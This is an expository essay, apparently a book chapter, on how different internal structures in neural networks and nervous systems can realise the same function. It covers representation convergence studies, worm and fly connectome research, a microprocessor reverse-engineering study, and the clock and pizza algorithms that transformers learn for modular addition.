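Kumar and colleagues call the trained networks fractured, because they handle one regularity, such as symmetry, in several disconnected places, and entangled, because features that should be independent affect each other. The trained network might be as orderly as the bred one, but in directions that don't line up with single units, like the signal v − u in the extended network A. To check, the researchers redrew the activations along the directions in which they varied most, which made the trained skull network look only slightly tidier. They also changed the weights in random directions, and again only the bred network changed in an orderly way. Networks with only ReLU units were fractured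 too.

The comparison covers only three pictures, and the researchers chose which weight changes to print, though they published all of them. The networks match on a grid of 256 by 256 pixels but could differ between those points, just as A and B differ between the four on/off inputs. Still, 65,536 matching inputs are far more than four, and the networks are organised in strikingly different ways. They are a better example of multiple realisability than the pyloric circuits, because someone explaining how the networks draw a skull would need a different explanation for each.

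The difference probably comes from the networks' histories. The bred skull's ancestors were symmetrical long before any of them looked like a face, so later changes built on that symmetry. The other network was trained directly to reproduce the skull, and nothing in its loss rewarded computing both halves in the same way.

It is much less certain that large language models are fractured. Kumar and colleagues' evidence includes a test in which GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers three times out of three but got chickens, ducks and geese wrong every time. GPT-4 gets both right. As they acknowledge, GPT-4 could have a single method for adding or could have learned more separate ones. A few answers aren't enough to determine which.

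### Whether separately trained networks converge

Other researchers have found similarities between separately trained networks. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) summarises earlier evidence that networks with different random starting weights develop similar representations, and that in some image networks individual features partly match one to one. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on a shared model of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text.

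Researchers test this by comparing which inputs produce similar hidden activations in each network. They can't compare the activations directly because the order of the units is arbitrary. For each input, one measure finds the nearest neighbours in each network's hidden activations and counts how many the networks share.

In network A, the nearest neighbour of "only x1 on" is "only x2 on", because the two inputs have identical hidden values. In network B, its nearest neighbours are "both off" and "both on". The other three inputs also have completely different nearest neighbours in the two networks, so the overlap is 0 even though the outputs are the same.

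Huh and colleagues found that the overlap between language models and image models grew as the language models became more capable. A score called CKA, which compares the whole pattern of distances between inputs and runs from 0 to 1, also grew. But Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that CKA can rise even when the representations are no more similar. Unrelated representations score above 0 if they have many units compared with the number of test inputs. Researchers also tend to report the best match between any two layers, and deeper networks have more pairs of layers that could match by chance.

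Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the test data, so that each image went with a random caption, and recalculating the scores. They then subtracted the level that shuffled data rarely reach from the real score and rescaled the result so that a perfect score remained 1. If that level is 0.4, for example, a raw score of 0.5 becomes (0.5 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4), or about 0.17. Across 204 pairs of language and image models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which inputs are close to each other but not on the distances between them.

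Later work has made both halves of this conclusion less certain. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that the correction itself can remove the CKA trend when researchers take the best match over all layers. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its direction, so networks may converge on distances after all. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reported that neighbour overlap collapsed on larger sets of test inputs. An input's ten nearest neighbours among 100,000 others are much closer to it than its ten nearest among 1,000, so the networks must agree about finer distinctions to overlap on the larger set. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the collapse to this.

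Some of the similarity also has nothing to do with learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters and found an average CKA of 0.612 for trained models and 0.864 for models with random weights. The untrained models resemble each other because of their architectures, and training made them less alike. A high CKA score alone is therefore poor evidence of a shared model of reality. The Platonic hypothesis could still be true, since trained models could still become more alike as they become more capable.

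Similar behaviour does not guarantee similar representations either. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) describes pairs of networks that were trained differently at first, then given the same training for up to 10,000 more steps. In 16 of 20 pairs, the two networks reached matching accuracy, but their internal representations still differed measurably. They also disagreed on about 3% of individual predictions, so they did not compute exactly the same function. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) reports that networks differing only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, organised their representations in visibly different ways early on, and that these differences lasted throughout training.

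Convergence and multiple realisability are compatible, because two networks can represent the same inputs as similar but compute those similarities in different ways. The evidence for convergence is a reason to look for the same features in different networks. But researchers still can't assume that an explanation of one network also holds for another that does the same task, because even networks trained on something as simple as modular addition can use different algorithms.

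## Reading function from a complete wiring diagram

Different structures can perform the same function, so you have to look inside a particular system to learn how it works. Since 1986, neuroscientists have had a nearly complete wiring diagram of the nervous system of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. Research on the worm since then gives some idea of how much a system's connections reveal about what it does.

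### Brenner's reason for mapping the worm

In *The importance of finding the wiring diagram*, a 1994 interview, the biologist Sydney Brenner explains why he began the wiring diagram project. He says that people who study behaviour usually watch what an animal does and then propose a mechanism, such as an oscillator in the brain that throws a switch. When the animal does something else, they propose another mechanism, and this never ends. To explain what the animal would do if it were glued to the bottom of a satellite, they would have to go up and look, then invent a mechanism. With a complete wiring diagram, Brenner says, you could compute the outputs from the inputs. If you could also prove that this was the only explanation, you would have the total explanation.

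Brenner took part of this idea from the mathematician John von Neumann, who suggested that the only theory of something as complicated as pattern recognition may be a device or algorithm that does it. Brenner didn't expect to find equations that explain behaviour the way equations explain orbits, so he wanted an algorithm. He thought that without the wiring diagram, people would be making the algorithm up.

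By 2012 the diagram was being used to argue against reading function from wiring. When Katz asked Chomsky about plans to map larger brains, Chomsky replied that nobody can predict what even this tiny worm will do, though its wiring is known. He suggested that researchers may be looking in the wrong place. Brenner also had doubts by then, and according to Katz he called mapping all the connections in a brain a "form of insanity".

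Chomsky's claim about prediction has held up well. *The biggest mystery in neuroscience, according to me*, an essay by a worm researcher, lists attempts to simulate the worm going back to about 1997, none of which produced a working worm. A model from 2024 covers 136 of the worm's 302 neurons. It can zigzag forward but, unlike real worms, it can't learn.

### What the diagram explained and what it left out

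Researchers may be able to explain some of the worm's behavior even if they cannot predict all of it. A worm wriggles backward when poked on the head and forward when touched on the tail. Scientific American's *The Connectome Debate* describes how Martin Chalfie, who worked in Brenner's laboratory in the 1980s, found the circuits responsible. Using the diagram and earlier experiments, he predicted that one set of interneurons, the neurons between the sensory and motor neurons, was involved in forward movement and another in backward movement. He tested this by destroying these neurons with a laser, and the results confirmed his predictions.

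This is the kind of explanation Cummins described. It breaks the worm's capacity to escape from a touch into detecting the touch, passing on a signal and moving the right muscles. It also assigns each job to particular cells, as the new mechanists require.

In a debate at Columbia University, the neuroscientist Anthony Movshon nevertheless said that the diagram by itself "has not explained anything". That is true if the emphasis is on "by itself". Chalfie also relied on earlier experiments, but he said that without the diagram nobody would have known which cells connect to which. Cornelia Bargmann, who has studied the worm for decades, says the diagram helped researchers learn much of what they know about its rapid behaviours.

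Slower and more complicated behaviours are harder to explain from the wiring diagram, because the signals pass through networks with many routes. Another worm researcher, Oliver Hobert, compares the diagram to a road map that shows where cars can drive but not where they are driving. The original diagram left out how strong the connections are. Diagrams of this kind also don't show whether a neuron excites or inhibits the next one, or which neuromodulators are present. Neuromodulators are chemicals that change how neurons behave. In crabs and lobsters, they can switch a neuron from one stomach rhythm to another.

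Networks A and B, the two small networks that compute XOR, show why such omissions matter. In both, each input connects to both hidden units, and both hidden units connect to the output, so a diagram that shows only connections is the same for A and B. It is also the same for the half-trained version of A, which computed "at least one is on". Adding the sign of each connection would distinguish A from B, because in B each input excites one hidden unit and inhibits the other. But it would not distinguish A from its half-trained version, which differs only in the strength of one connection, with a weight from h2 to the output of −1 instead of −2.

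### Following signals through the worm

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how signals travel between the worm's neurons. They bred worms whose neurons respond to purple light and contain a protein that glows more brightly when the neuron is active. Every 30 seconds they activated one neuron with a laser and watched the others. They did this in 113 worms, for up to 40 minutes each, and covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of the possible pairs in the head.

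In 1,310 of these pairs, or 6%, activating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other. The signal could have travelled directly or through other neurons. Directly connected pairs were more likely to show this effect, but in many of them the second neuron reliably failed to respond.

The researchers built a simulation to find out what responses they should have expected. They took the number of synapses from the wiring diagram, estimated from gene activity which connections are excitatory, and made common assumptions about timing. Pairs of neurons with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones. But overall, the simulation's predictions were worse than assigning the average response to every pair.

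The simulation might have failed only because its connections had the wrong strengths and signs. The researchers therefore used a computer to find the values that best fitted the measurements, without adding connections to the diagram. The fit improved but was still poor.

This is partly because neurons also communicate without synapses. They release small proteins called neuropeptides, which drift through the surrounding fluid to other cells. In mutant worms that have trouble releasing them, signals matched the wiring diagram somewhat better. The neuron RID, for example, has only a few weak outgoing connections, and the simulation predicted that three types of neuron would not respond to it. In normal worms all three responded strongly, but in the mutants their responses were weaker or absent. The researchers found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only this way, often about as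 quickly as other pairs.

These worms were not quite normal, because the researchers had immobilised them and their strain crawls much more slowly than ordinary worms even when free to move. The simulation may also rest on wrong assumptions. But even if it does, the directly connected pairs that didn't respond and the neurons that responded to RID don't match the diagram.

The measurements also predicted better than the wiring diagram did which neurons tend to be active together in an undisturbed worm. Chomsky was partly right to suggest that researchers were looking in the wrong place, since some of the signals they needed to know about don't pass through the wiring. But a table of which neurons affect which is mostly a list of input-output relations, and it can improve predictions without explaining how the worm decides whether to turn left.

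### A chip with no missing data

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied a system that researchers already fully understand, the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor that ran the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had photographed the chip and mapped the connections among its 3,510 transistors, which are tiny switches. Jonas and Kording used this map to simulate the chip perfectly. They had the simulated chip start three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and studied it with standard methods from neuroscience.

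The researchers knew what a good explanation of the chip would look like. The chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding two stored numbers. The part that does arithmetic contains adders, the adders consist of logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors. Engineering students learn this functional analysis, which assigns each simpler capacity to a known part of the chip.

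Neuroscientists often study lesions to find out what an animal can no longer do when part of its brain is damaged. Jonas and Kording removed each transistor in turn and checked whether the games still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 were necessary for only one or two of the games.

The chip's transistors do simple jobs that aren't specific to any game, though one might conclude that some of them are specifically for Donkey Kong. Suppose a fault stops a pocket calculator from carrying digits. It still adds 2 and 3 correctly but gets 7 and 6 wrong. Someone who tried only these two sums might think the faulty part was for adding 7 and 6.

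Another common method is to measure a neuron's tuning, or how its activity varies with some property of what the animal sees. Jonas and Kording counted how often each transistor switched on and compared this with the brightness of the pixel the chip had just displayed. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but none of the five shown in the paper has anything directly to do with it. The researchers think the tuning probably comes from differences between stages of the game. If the title screen is dark and the next screen is bright, for example, any transistor that switches more often during the second screen will seem tuned to brightness.

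Other methods did slightly better. One looked for parts of the chip whose activity helps predict the activity of other parts. It correctly found that the registers, which store numbers, affect the accumulator, which holds results, but when the chip ran Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. Another method summarised the activity of all the transistors in six signals, some of which closely followed the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory. These findings are correct, but they don't come close to explaining how the chip carries out instructions.

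One objection is that methods designed for brains may work well on brains even if they fail on chips. Jonas and Kording list many differences between the two. Neurons are noisy, each has far more inputs than a transistor, and they evolved rather than being designed by a small team of engineers. Jonas and Kording reply that most of the differences should make the chip easier to understand, since it is small, has only one type of transistor and can be used for any experiment.

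Jonas and Kording's study is a good reply to anyone who thinks neuroscience mainly needs more data, because they had all the data they could want. It is less convincing as evidence that the methods fail on brains, since a method may depend on something brains have and the chip lacks. For example, averaging the activity of a region makes more sense if neighbouring cells have related functions. Jonas and Kording accept that brain areas may be more specialised in this way than regions of the chip, though they suspect the specialisation is partly an illusion.

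One could also object to the choice of games, because starting a game involves many different operations. Jonas and Kording agree that they would have learned more from the lesions if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation, but they answer that it is extremely difficult to find something an animal does that uses only one aspect of its brain. Their experiment therefore shows how little these methods reveal when the researcher hasn't isolated a task. It doesn't show that the chip is impossible to understand from its wiring.

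In *Connectomes*, a review of research on wiring diagrams, Kyllmann and Keesey (2026) argue for mapping brains by comparing them to microprocessors, which they say nobody could reverse-engineer without knowing the wiring. Their argument is compatible with Jonas and Kording's results, which depended on having the chip's wiring diagram.

### Combining the wiring with a task

Marr recommended beginning with the task a system performs. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues combined this approach with a wiring diagram in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024). They built a model of the part of a fruit fly's brain that detects motion, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. They knew which neurons connect, how many synapses each connection has, and whether it excites or inhibits. They didn't know how quickly each type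 of neuron responds, its resting voltage, or the strength of a single synapse between one type and another. They found these 734 values by training the model with gradient descent to detect motion in video clips.

They trained 50 models in this way, without recordings from real flies, and then compared the models with 26 earlier studies. For 32 of the cell types, biologists already knew whether the cells respond more to light getting brighter or darker. The typical prediction of the ten best models was right for all 32. These models also predicted that T4 and T5 cells detect moving edges, as biologists had found.

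Accurate predictions required both the wiring and training on the task. When the researchers kept the wiring but chose the unknown parameters at random, the models still predicted responses to brightness well, but not the directions of motion that cells prefer. Models trained with only a coarse diagram of which cell types connect made poor predictions.

Even the wiring and the task together allowed more than one solution. In some of the trained models, T4c cells preferred upward motion, as they do in real flies. In others, they preferred downward motion or no direction at all. The average error on the task was 5.297 for the upward group and 5.316 for the downward group, a difference of less than half a percent. In one of these two groups, Mi4 cells responded to brightening and Mi9 cells to darkening, while in the other the responses were reversed. A biologist who measures which direction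 T4c prefers can rule out the wrong group and so also learn how Mi4 and Mi9 respond.

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied this problem more generally in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*. They trained one artificial network, the student, to reproduce the activity of another, the teacher. Both had the same connections, but the properties of their neurons and synapses differed. They found that the connections often do not determine a network's activity, even when the network performs a specific task. Recording from a small number of the teacher's neurons can remove the ambiguity. Their theory can also help researchers choose which neurons to record, according to their summary for the van Vreeswijk Theoretical Neuroscience Seminar (2024).

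Networks A and B are a very small example, since they have the same connections and perform the same task. If we turn on both inputs and record h1, we get 2 in A and 0 in B, so one measurement is enough to tell them apart.

Lappalainen and colleagues ran a similar test with artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits. They gave a second network the same connections as the original but not their strengths, trained it on the same task, and compared the activity of corresponding units. When the networks had 10% of the possible connections, the typical correlation was 0.85. With 80%, it fell to 0.38, because more unknown strengths leave more ways to do the task. When the researchers also supplied rough estimates of the strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 however many connections there were.

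### Simulating a whole fly brain

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used much simpler neurons but modelled the fly's entire central brain, about 127,400 neurons. They didn't train the model on a task. It has one adjustable number, which sets how much a single synapse changes the voltage of the next neuron.

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with. When Shiu and colleagues activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, a motor neuron that lifts the proboscis fired in every run. When they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only 1 of 100 runs. The response therefore depends on the fly's actual wiring, not just on having many neurons.

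They also tested the model on 106 types of neuron in the feeding region. It predicted that activating 11 of them would extend the proboscis, and 10 of these did so in live flies. Another 4 types also extended it, out of the 95 for which the model had predicted no effect. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%, but predicting no effect every time would have been right about 92, or 87%. The more impressive result is that the model found 10 of the 14 types that extend the proboscis, with only one false alarm.

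The model's mistakes are also informative. Activating a type of neuron called Phantom makes live flies extend the proboscis, but it had no such effect in the model. Phantom inhibits a neuron called Scapula, which inhibits another called Roundup, which helps drive the motor neuron. The researchers suspect that Phantom works by stopping Scapula from inhibiting Roundup. The model can't reproduce this because its neurons are silent until something excites them, so Scapula isn't already inhibiting Roundup. The model also missed the role of a type called Usnea, which probably relies on neuropeptides. Disabling a gene that Usnea needs to make them had the same effect as silencing the cells.

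Researchers can predict some functions without simulating the whole brain. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) inferred from the fly's wiring that three Dm3 cell types and three other types probably help the fly see shapes by responding to the orientation of what is in view. Kyllmann and Keesey report that recordings from live flies later confirmed the prediction about Dm3. They describe several other cases in which researchers predicted a fly circuit's function from its wiring and then verified it by experiment, but still conclude that the wiring is "necessary but rarely sufficient".

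Seung's prediction is good evidence that structure can reveal function. But he already knew that these cells belong to the visual system and which of them receive signals from the eye. Predicting their function from the same diagram without labels would have been much harder.

### Missing data and missing explanation

When researchers can't explain what a worm or fly does, it is partly because they don't know how strong many synapses are, which neurons are active at rest or which chemicals are present. Better measurements would help, as they did when Randi and colleagues found signals that the worm's wiring diagram doesn't show.

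Jonas and Kording's simulation of the chip produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second, and more of the same data would not have helped them. They lacked an explanation that would group some of the transistors into an adder and others into a register and show how these work together.

A trained neural network is like the chip in this respect. Researchers can read every weight, and no chemicals drift from one unit to another. If researchers still don't understand how the network works, they lack an explanation rather than a measurement.

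Brenner's satellite test doesn't distinguish these two problems. Anyone can find out what a trained network will do with an unfamiliar input by running it, so by this test every trained network already has an explanation. But someone can copy the network's files and run them without learning anything about how it works. Chomsky's example of predicting events outside a window also suggests that accurate predictions are not enough for an explanation.

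Brenner's other condition, that the explanation be unique, is harder to meet. Even the weights of network A fit two different descriptions of what h2 does.

Engineers designed the chip, so Jonas and Kording could compare their results with a description they knew to be correct. But nobody designed the internal organisation of a trained network, and the network that gradient descent trained to draw a skull suggests that this organisation can be very disorderly. Von Neumann's suggestion might then apply to some networks, and no account of how they recognise a face would be simpler than the network itself. We cannot rule this out in advance, but nobody has shown that it is true of trained networks in general.

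Neural network researchers also record which inputs activate each unit and remove units to see what changes, so they can make the same mistakes as someone looking for a Donkey Kong transistor. They can avoid some of these by giving a network thousands of inputs that all require the same operation, which is hard to do with an animal. But they still need an idea of what to look for. Jonas and Kording think a hypothesis about the chip's structure would be fairly easy to test if someone had the right one. A researcher who suspects that a group of transistors is an adder can feed it pairs of numbers and see whether it adds them, but a list of which games fail to start gives them no reason to try this.

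## A small network explained: modular addition

The best-known algorithm that researchers have recovered from a trained network's weights also performs addition. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a network that adds whole numbers modulo 113, which means that it keeps the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 100 + 50 is 150, so the answer is 37. A 12-hour clock works the same way, since five hours after 10 o'clock is 3 o'clock.

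The network is a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Its input is two numbers, a and b, followed by an equals sign. Each number is one of 113 unrelated symbols, so nothing in the input shows that 5 comes after 4. An embedding table turns each symbol into a list of 128 values. Four attention heads then carry information from a and b to the position of the equals sign. Each head takes a weighted average of the information at the two numbers. The weights also depend on a and b, so a head can in effect multiply a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. The result goes through a hidden layer of 512 ReLU units. The output weights then give each of the 113 possible answers a score (a logit), and the answer with the highest score is the network's output.

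### Adding by turning a circle

Suppose we space the numbers 0 to p − 1 evenly around a circle, so that the number a is at an angle of 2πa/p. Adding two numbers modulo p then means adding their angles, because full turns make no difference. The network stores each number's position on several circles, using the cosine and sine of its angle on each. On the circle with frequency k, the angle is 2πka/p, so counting from 0 to p takes you around k times.

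We can work through an example by hand with p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4. The sum is 9, so the right answer is 2. At k = 1, neighbouring numbers are about 51 degrees apart. This puts 5 at 257 degrees, with a cosine of −0.22 and a sine of −0.97, and 4 at 206 degrees, with a cosine of −0.90 and a sine of −0.43. Two identities from school trigonometry combine them:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

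sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

These give −0.22 and 0.97, which is the position of 2 on the circle, at 103 degrees.

To turn this position into an answer, the network scores each candidate c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), which is 1 when c is right and lower otherwise. A third identity shows that this score is the product of the cosines of the summed angle and c's angle, plus the product of their sines. The cosine and sine of c's angle are the same for every input, so they can serve as fixed output weights. The network adds up each candidate's scores from all its circles.

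| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

With the frequency k = 1 alone, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.62, which is a small gap. When the scores for all three frequencies are added, the right answer scores 3 and every other candidate scores −0.5.

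With 113 numbers, a single circle leaves much smaller gaps. At k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 is 112 and a full turn is 113. At k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. A handful of frequencies is therefore enough to single out the right answer.

### The evidence from the weights

Many algorithms would give the same answers, so Nanda and colleagues needed evidence that the network uses this one. They began by applying a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of values as a sum of waves, to the embedding table. Of the 56 possible frequencies, only six were noticeably strong, and the rest of the network mainly used five of these: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

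The same frequencies appear in the output weights. The output depends almost entirely on ten directions in the hidden layer, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Along each direction, the cosine or sine of the summed angle accounts for 93% to 98% of the variation in the hidden activations. The network therefore contains the intermediate result the algorithm requires, though it is spread across many units.

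A formula using sines and cosines of a single frequency fitted the activations of 433 of the 512 hidden units well. When Nanda and colleagues replaced these activations with the formula's values, the loss rose by only 3% and the network made no mistakes. Deleting the ten directions from the hidden layer raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than giving all 113 answers an equal chance (about 4.73).

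They also removed frequencies from the logits. Removing any of the five made the loss much worse, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%. This is weaker evidence about the mechanism than the changes to the hidden layer, because it only shows which patterns in the output matter, while the hidden-layer changes test a step inside the network.

The account is less complete about how the network multiplies sines and cosines. Only two of the four attention heads multiply them, one for frequency 35 and one for 52. The other two heads mainly make the embeddings larger. The ReLU units presumably compute the products for the remaining three frequencies, though a ReLU doesn't multiply its inputs.

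Four more networks with the same architecture and different random starting weights used the same algorithm, but the frequencies varied between training runs. One network, for example, used 2, 9, 19 and 31.

### From memorising to generalising

Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon answered all the training pairs correctly but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), its accuracy on the test pairs rose to nearly 100%. Alethea Power and colleagues had reported this kind of delayed generalisation in 2022 and called it grokking.

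The network appears to learn addition suddenly. To see what was happening inside it, Nanda and colleagues measured two losses on copies of the network saved during training. The first was the loss on the training pairs after removing the five frequencies from the logits. Removing them should do little harm if the network has only memorised the pairs. The second was the loss with only those frequencies kept, which should fall as the circles begin to work.

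The network memorised the training pairs in the first 1,400 epochs. Over the next 8,000, its training and test losses stayed flat, but removing the five frequencies hurt its performance more and more, and keeping only those frequencies began to give better results. The network was building the circles while it still relied partly on memorisation. The test loss dropped suddenly only between about epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as the network lost the memorised solution.

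The likely cause is weight decay, a rule that shrinks all the weights slightly at each step of training. A weight stays large only if it keeps lowering the loss. The circles solve the task with smaller weights than memorising requires, so weight decay favours them. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks didn't grok.

Vikrant Varma and colleagues developed this explanation further in 2023, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recounts. They described memorising and generalising circuits that differ in efficiency and compete under weight decay. From this they predicted, and then found, two new effects. A network that has grokked can lose its ability to generalise if it continues training on too little data, and a network trained on an intermediate amount of data can grok only partially. Successful predictions like these are better evidence for an explanation than its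 fit to one training run.

Nanda and colleagues chose the five frequencies used in both measures by examining the finished network, so they could trace its progress only in retrospect. They say they have no general way to predict when a network will grok.

### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this algorithm the clock and found that similar networks could use a different one. They trained transformers to add modulo 59. Some had ordinary attention. In others, every head gave a and b the same fixed weight, so attention could add the embeddings but not multiply them.

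The networks with fixed attention still placed the numbers on circles, but took the midpoint between a and b. In the example with p = 7, the midpoint between 5 and 4 lies 0.90 from the centre, at 231 degrees. Doubling this angle gives 463 degrees, which is the same as 103 degrees, the position of 2. The numbers 3 and 6 also add to 2 modulo 7, and their midpoint lies in the same direction, but only 0.22 from the centre.

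The midpoints of all pairs with the same answer lie on one line through the centre, so the network only has to compute which line a midpoint is on. These lines divide the circle into slices, which is why the algorithm is called "pizza". It needs absolute values rather than products, and two ReLU units can compute an absolute value, as they do in network B, the second XOR network.

The pizza's weakness is that midpoints near the centre are hard to tell apart. On a clock face, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8, so both pairs have their midpoint exactly at the centre, although their sums are 8 and 10. The pizza's score is the clock's score multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre. For the right answer at k = 1, the pizza's score is 0.90 for 5 + 4 but 0.22 for 3 + 6, while the clock's score is 1 for both.

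This distinction let Zhong and colleagues test which algorithm a network used. In a network with fixed attention, they kept one circle and removed the others. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the network's logits, and the clock formula about 75%. The network's accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between a and b. When they did the same to a network with ordinary attention, its accuracy didn't depend on the difference between a and b. With all their circles, both networks were always right, because the other circles corrected each circle's errors.

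Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with attention between these extremes. Those with more variable attention tended to use the clock, those with less variable attention tended to use the pizza, and some may mix the two. Many networks fitted neither description. Only about 34% of the one-layer transformers met the researchers' criterion for circular embeddings, and at most 12% of those with two to four layers did. The criterion was strict, but the researchers left the other networks largely unexplained.

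Zhong and colleagues hadn't fully explained the pizza algorithm either. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that they ran the ReLU layer on every input to confirm that it doubles the angle, but didn't show how it does so. That paper treats the layer as approximating an integral, with each unit contributing one thin slice of the area under a curve. In Cummins's terms, Zhong and colleagues had broken addition into simpler capacities, and the later paper broke one of those down further.

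### One algorithm or two

Two papers from 2025 argue that the clock and the pizza are more alike than they seem. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares both to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us identify a number by its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The numbers that fit the first remainder are 3, 10, 17 and so on, those that fit the second are 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is on both lists.

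The exact theorem doesn't help with 113, which is prime, but a network can use its circles in a similar way. On the circle with k = 14, numbers that differ by 8 are neighbours, so if the right answer is 0, then 8, 16, 97 and 105 also score well. On the circle with k = 35, 8 and 105 score badly, but 16 and 97 still score about 0.96. A third circle, with k = 52, rules those out. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies needed for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the networks they trained followed this pattern. They also found that the hidden units of clock networks, pizza networks and simpler networks without attention all fit this description.

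They compare the result to a search procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures. The comparison makes the claim of unity rather weak, since two programs can share a strategy and still take different steps. Whether the clock and the pizza count as one algorithm then depends on how finely we describe them, which is a familiar difficulty with multiple realisability.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make the stronger claim that the clock doesn't arise naturally at all. They downloaded one of Zhong and colleagues' clock networks and one of their pizza networks and looked at what enters the hidden layer. In both networks the pairs were spread over a disc, as the pizza predicts, whereas a true clock would have put every pair with the same sum at one point on the edge of a circle.

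They then trained 703 networks of each type and compared which inputs most strongly activate the hidden units. On their measure, networks with ordinary and fixed attention were only about 0.03 apart, though the difference was statistically significant. Both were at least 0.17 from networks that keep the two embeddings separate instead of adding them. But on one of Zhong and colleagues' measures, which compares how the logits respond to small changes in each embedding, the gap between ordinary and fixed attention was 0.78, which the paper labels very strong.

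The disc is good evidence that ordinary attention does less of the multiplying than the clock account implied. This fits the original network, in which only two of the four heads multiplied anything. Most of Nanda and colleagues' evidence still holds, because it concerns the hidden layer's output, where both algorithms produce the cosine and sine of the summed angle. But the networks fail differently when researchers remove all but one circle, and someone who knew only the shared algorithm could not predict which network would start to depend on the difference between a and b. The networks seem to share a strategy but carry it out differently, with mixtures in between.

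### What knowledge of the task contributed

The researchers knew exactly what these networks compute before they looked inside, so they could check every possible input and knew that a + b and a − b were natural quantities to look for.

They also knew the order of the numbers, which the Fourier transform relies on. If someone had replaced the numbers with 113 meaningless symbols, the network would have trained in the same way, because it receives the numbers as unrelated symbols anyway. But a researcher who listed the symbols in an arbitrary order and ran a Fourier transform would have seen noise. The circles would still be there, but she would have to find them without knowing the symbols' order.

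However, knowing the function didn't reveal the algorithm. A network could add modulo 113 by looking up each answer in a table, or by adding normally and subtracting 113 when the total is 113 or more. The definition of modular addition doesn't involve cosines. According to the paper, Tom Lieberum noticed surprising periodic patterns inside the network early on, and Nanda later worked out the algorithm by reverse-engineering the weights. The pizza algorithm also surprised researchers who already knew the task and the clock algorithm.

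Researchers could work out from this network's structure what it computes and how, but only because they could already label its inputs and outputs. Jonas and Kording thought someone studying a chip would need a specific hypothesis to test. These researchers had one, but they got it by looking inside the network.

### Why training forms circles

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that training won't necessarily find a particular algorithm for modular addition just because the algorithm works. It also objects that a theory that analyses the weights as waves from the start assumes part of what it should explain. The paper instead tries to derive the waves from statistics of the training data, which determine the largest terms in the gradient early in training.

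He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied how individual units acquire their frequencies. They trained a network with 512 hidden units to add modulo 23. A unit's random starting weights contain a little of all 11 possible frequencies. Its input and output weights strengthen each other, so a frequency that starts out stronger grows by a larger percentage at each step and soon dominates. Each unit ends up with the frequency that started with the best combination of strength and alignment between its input and output waves, a process He and colleagues call a lottery. They proved their main results for units that square their input, and ran most of their experiments with ReLU units.

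Each unit's signal is noisy, but the units that share a frequency have waves with evenly spread starting points, so much of the noise cancels when the network adds their signals. No single unit performs the modular addition, so removing one unit at a time would reveal little about the algorithm.

Circles are useful for addition, which, together with weight decay, helps explain why a network has them. The network's random starting weights help determine which circles it has, which explains why Nanda and colleagues' five networks used different frequencies.

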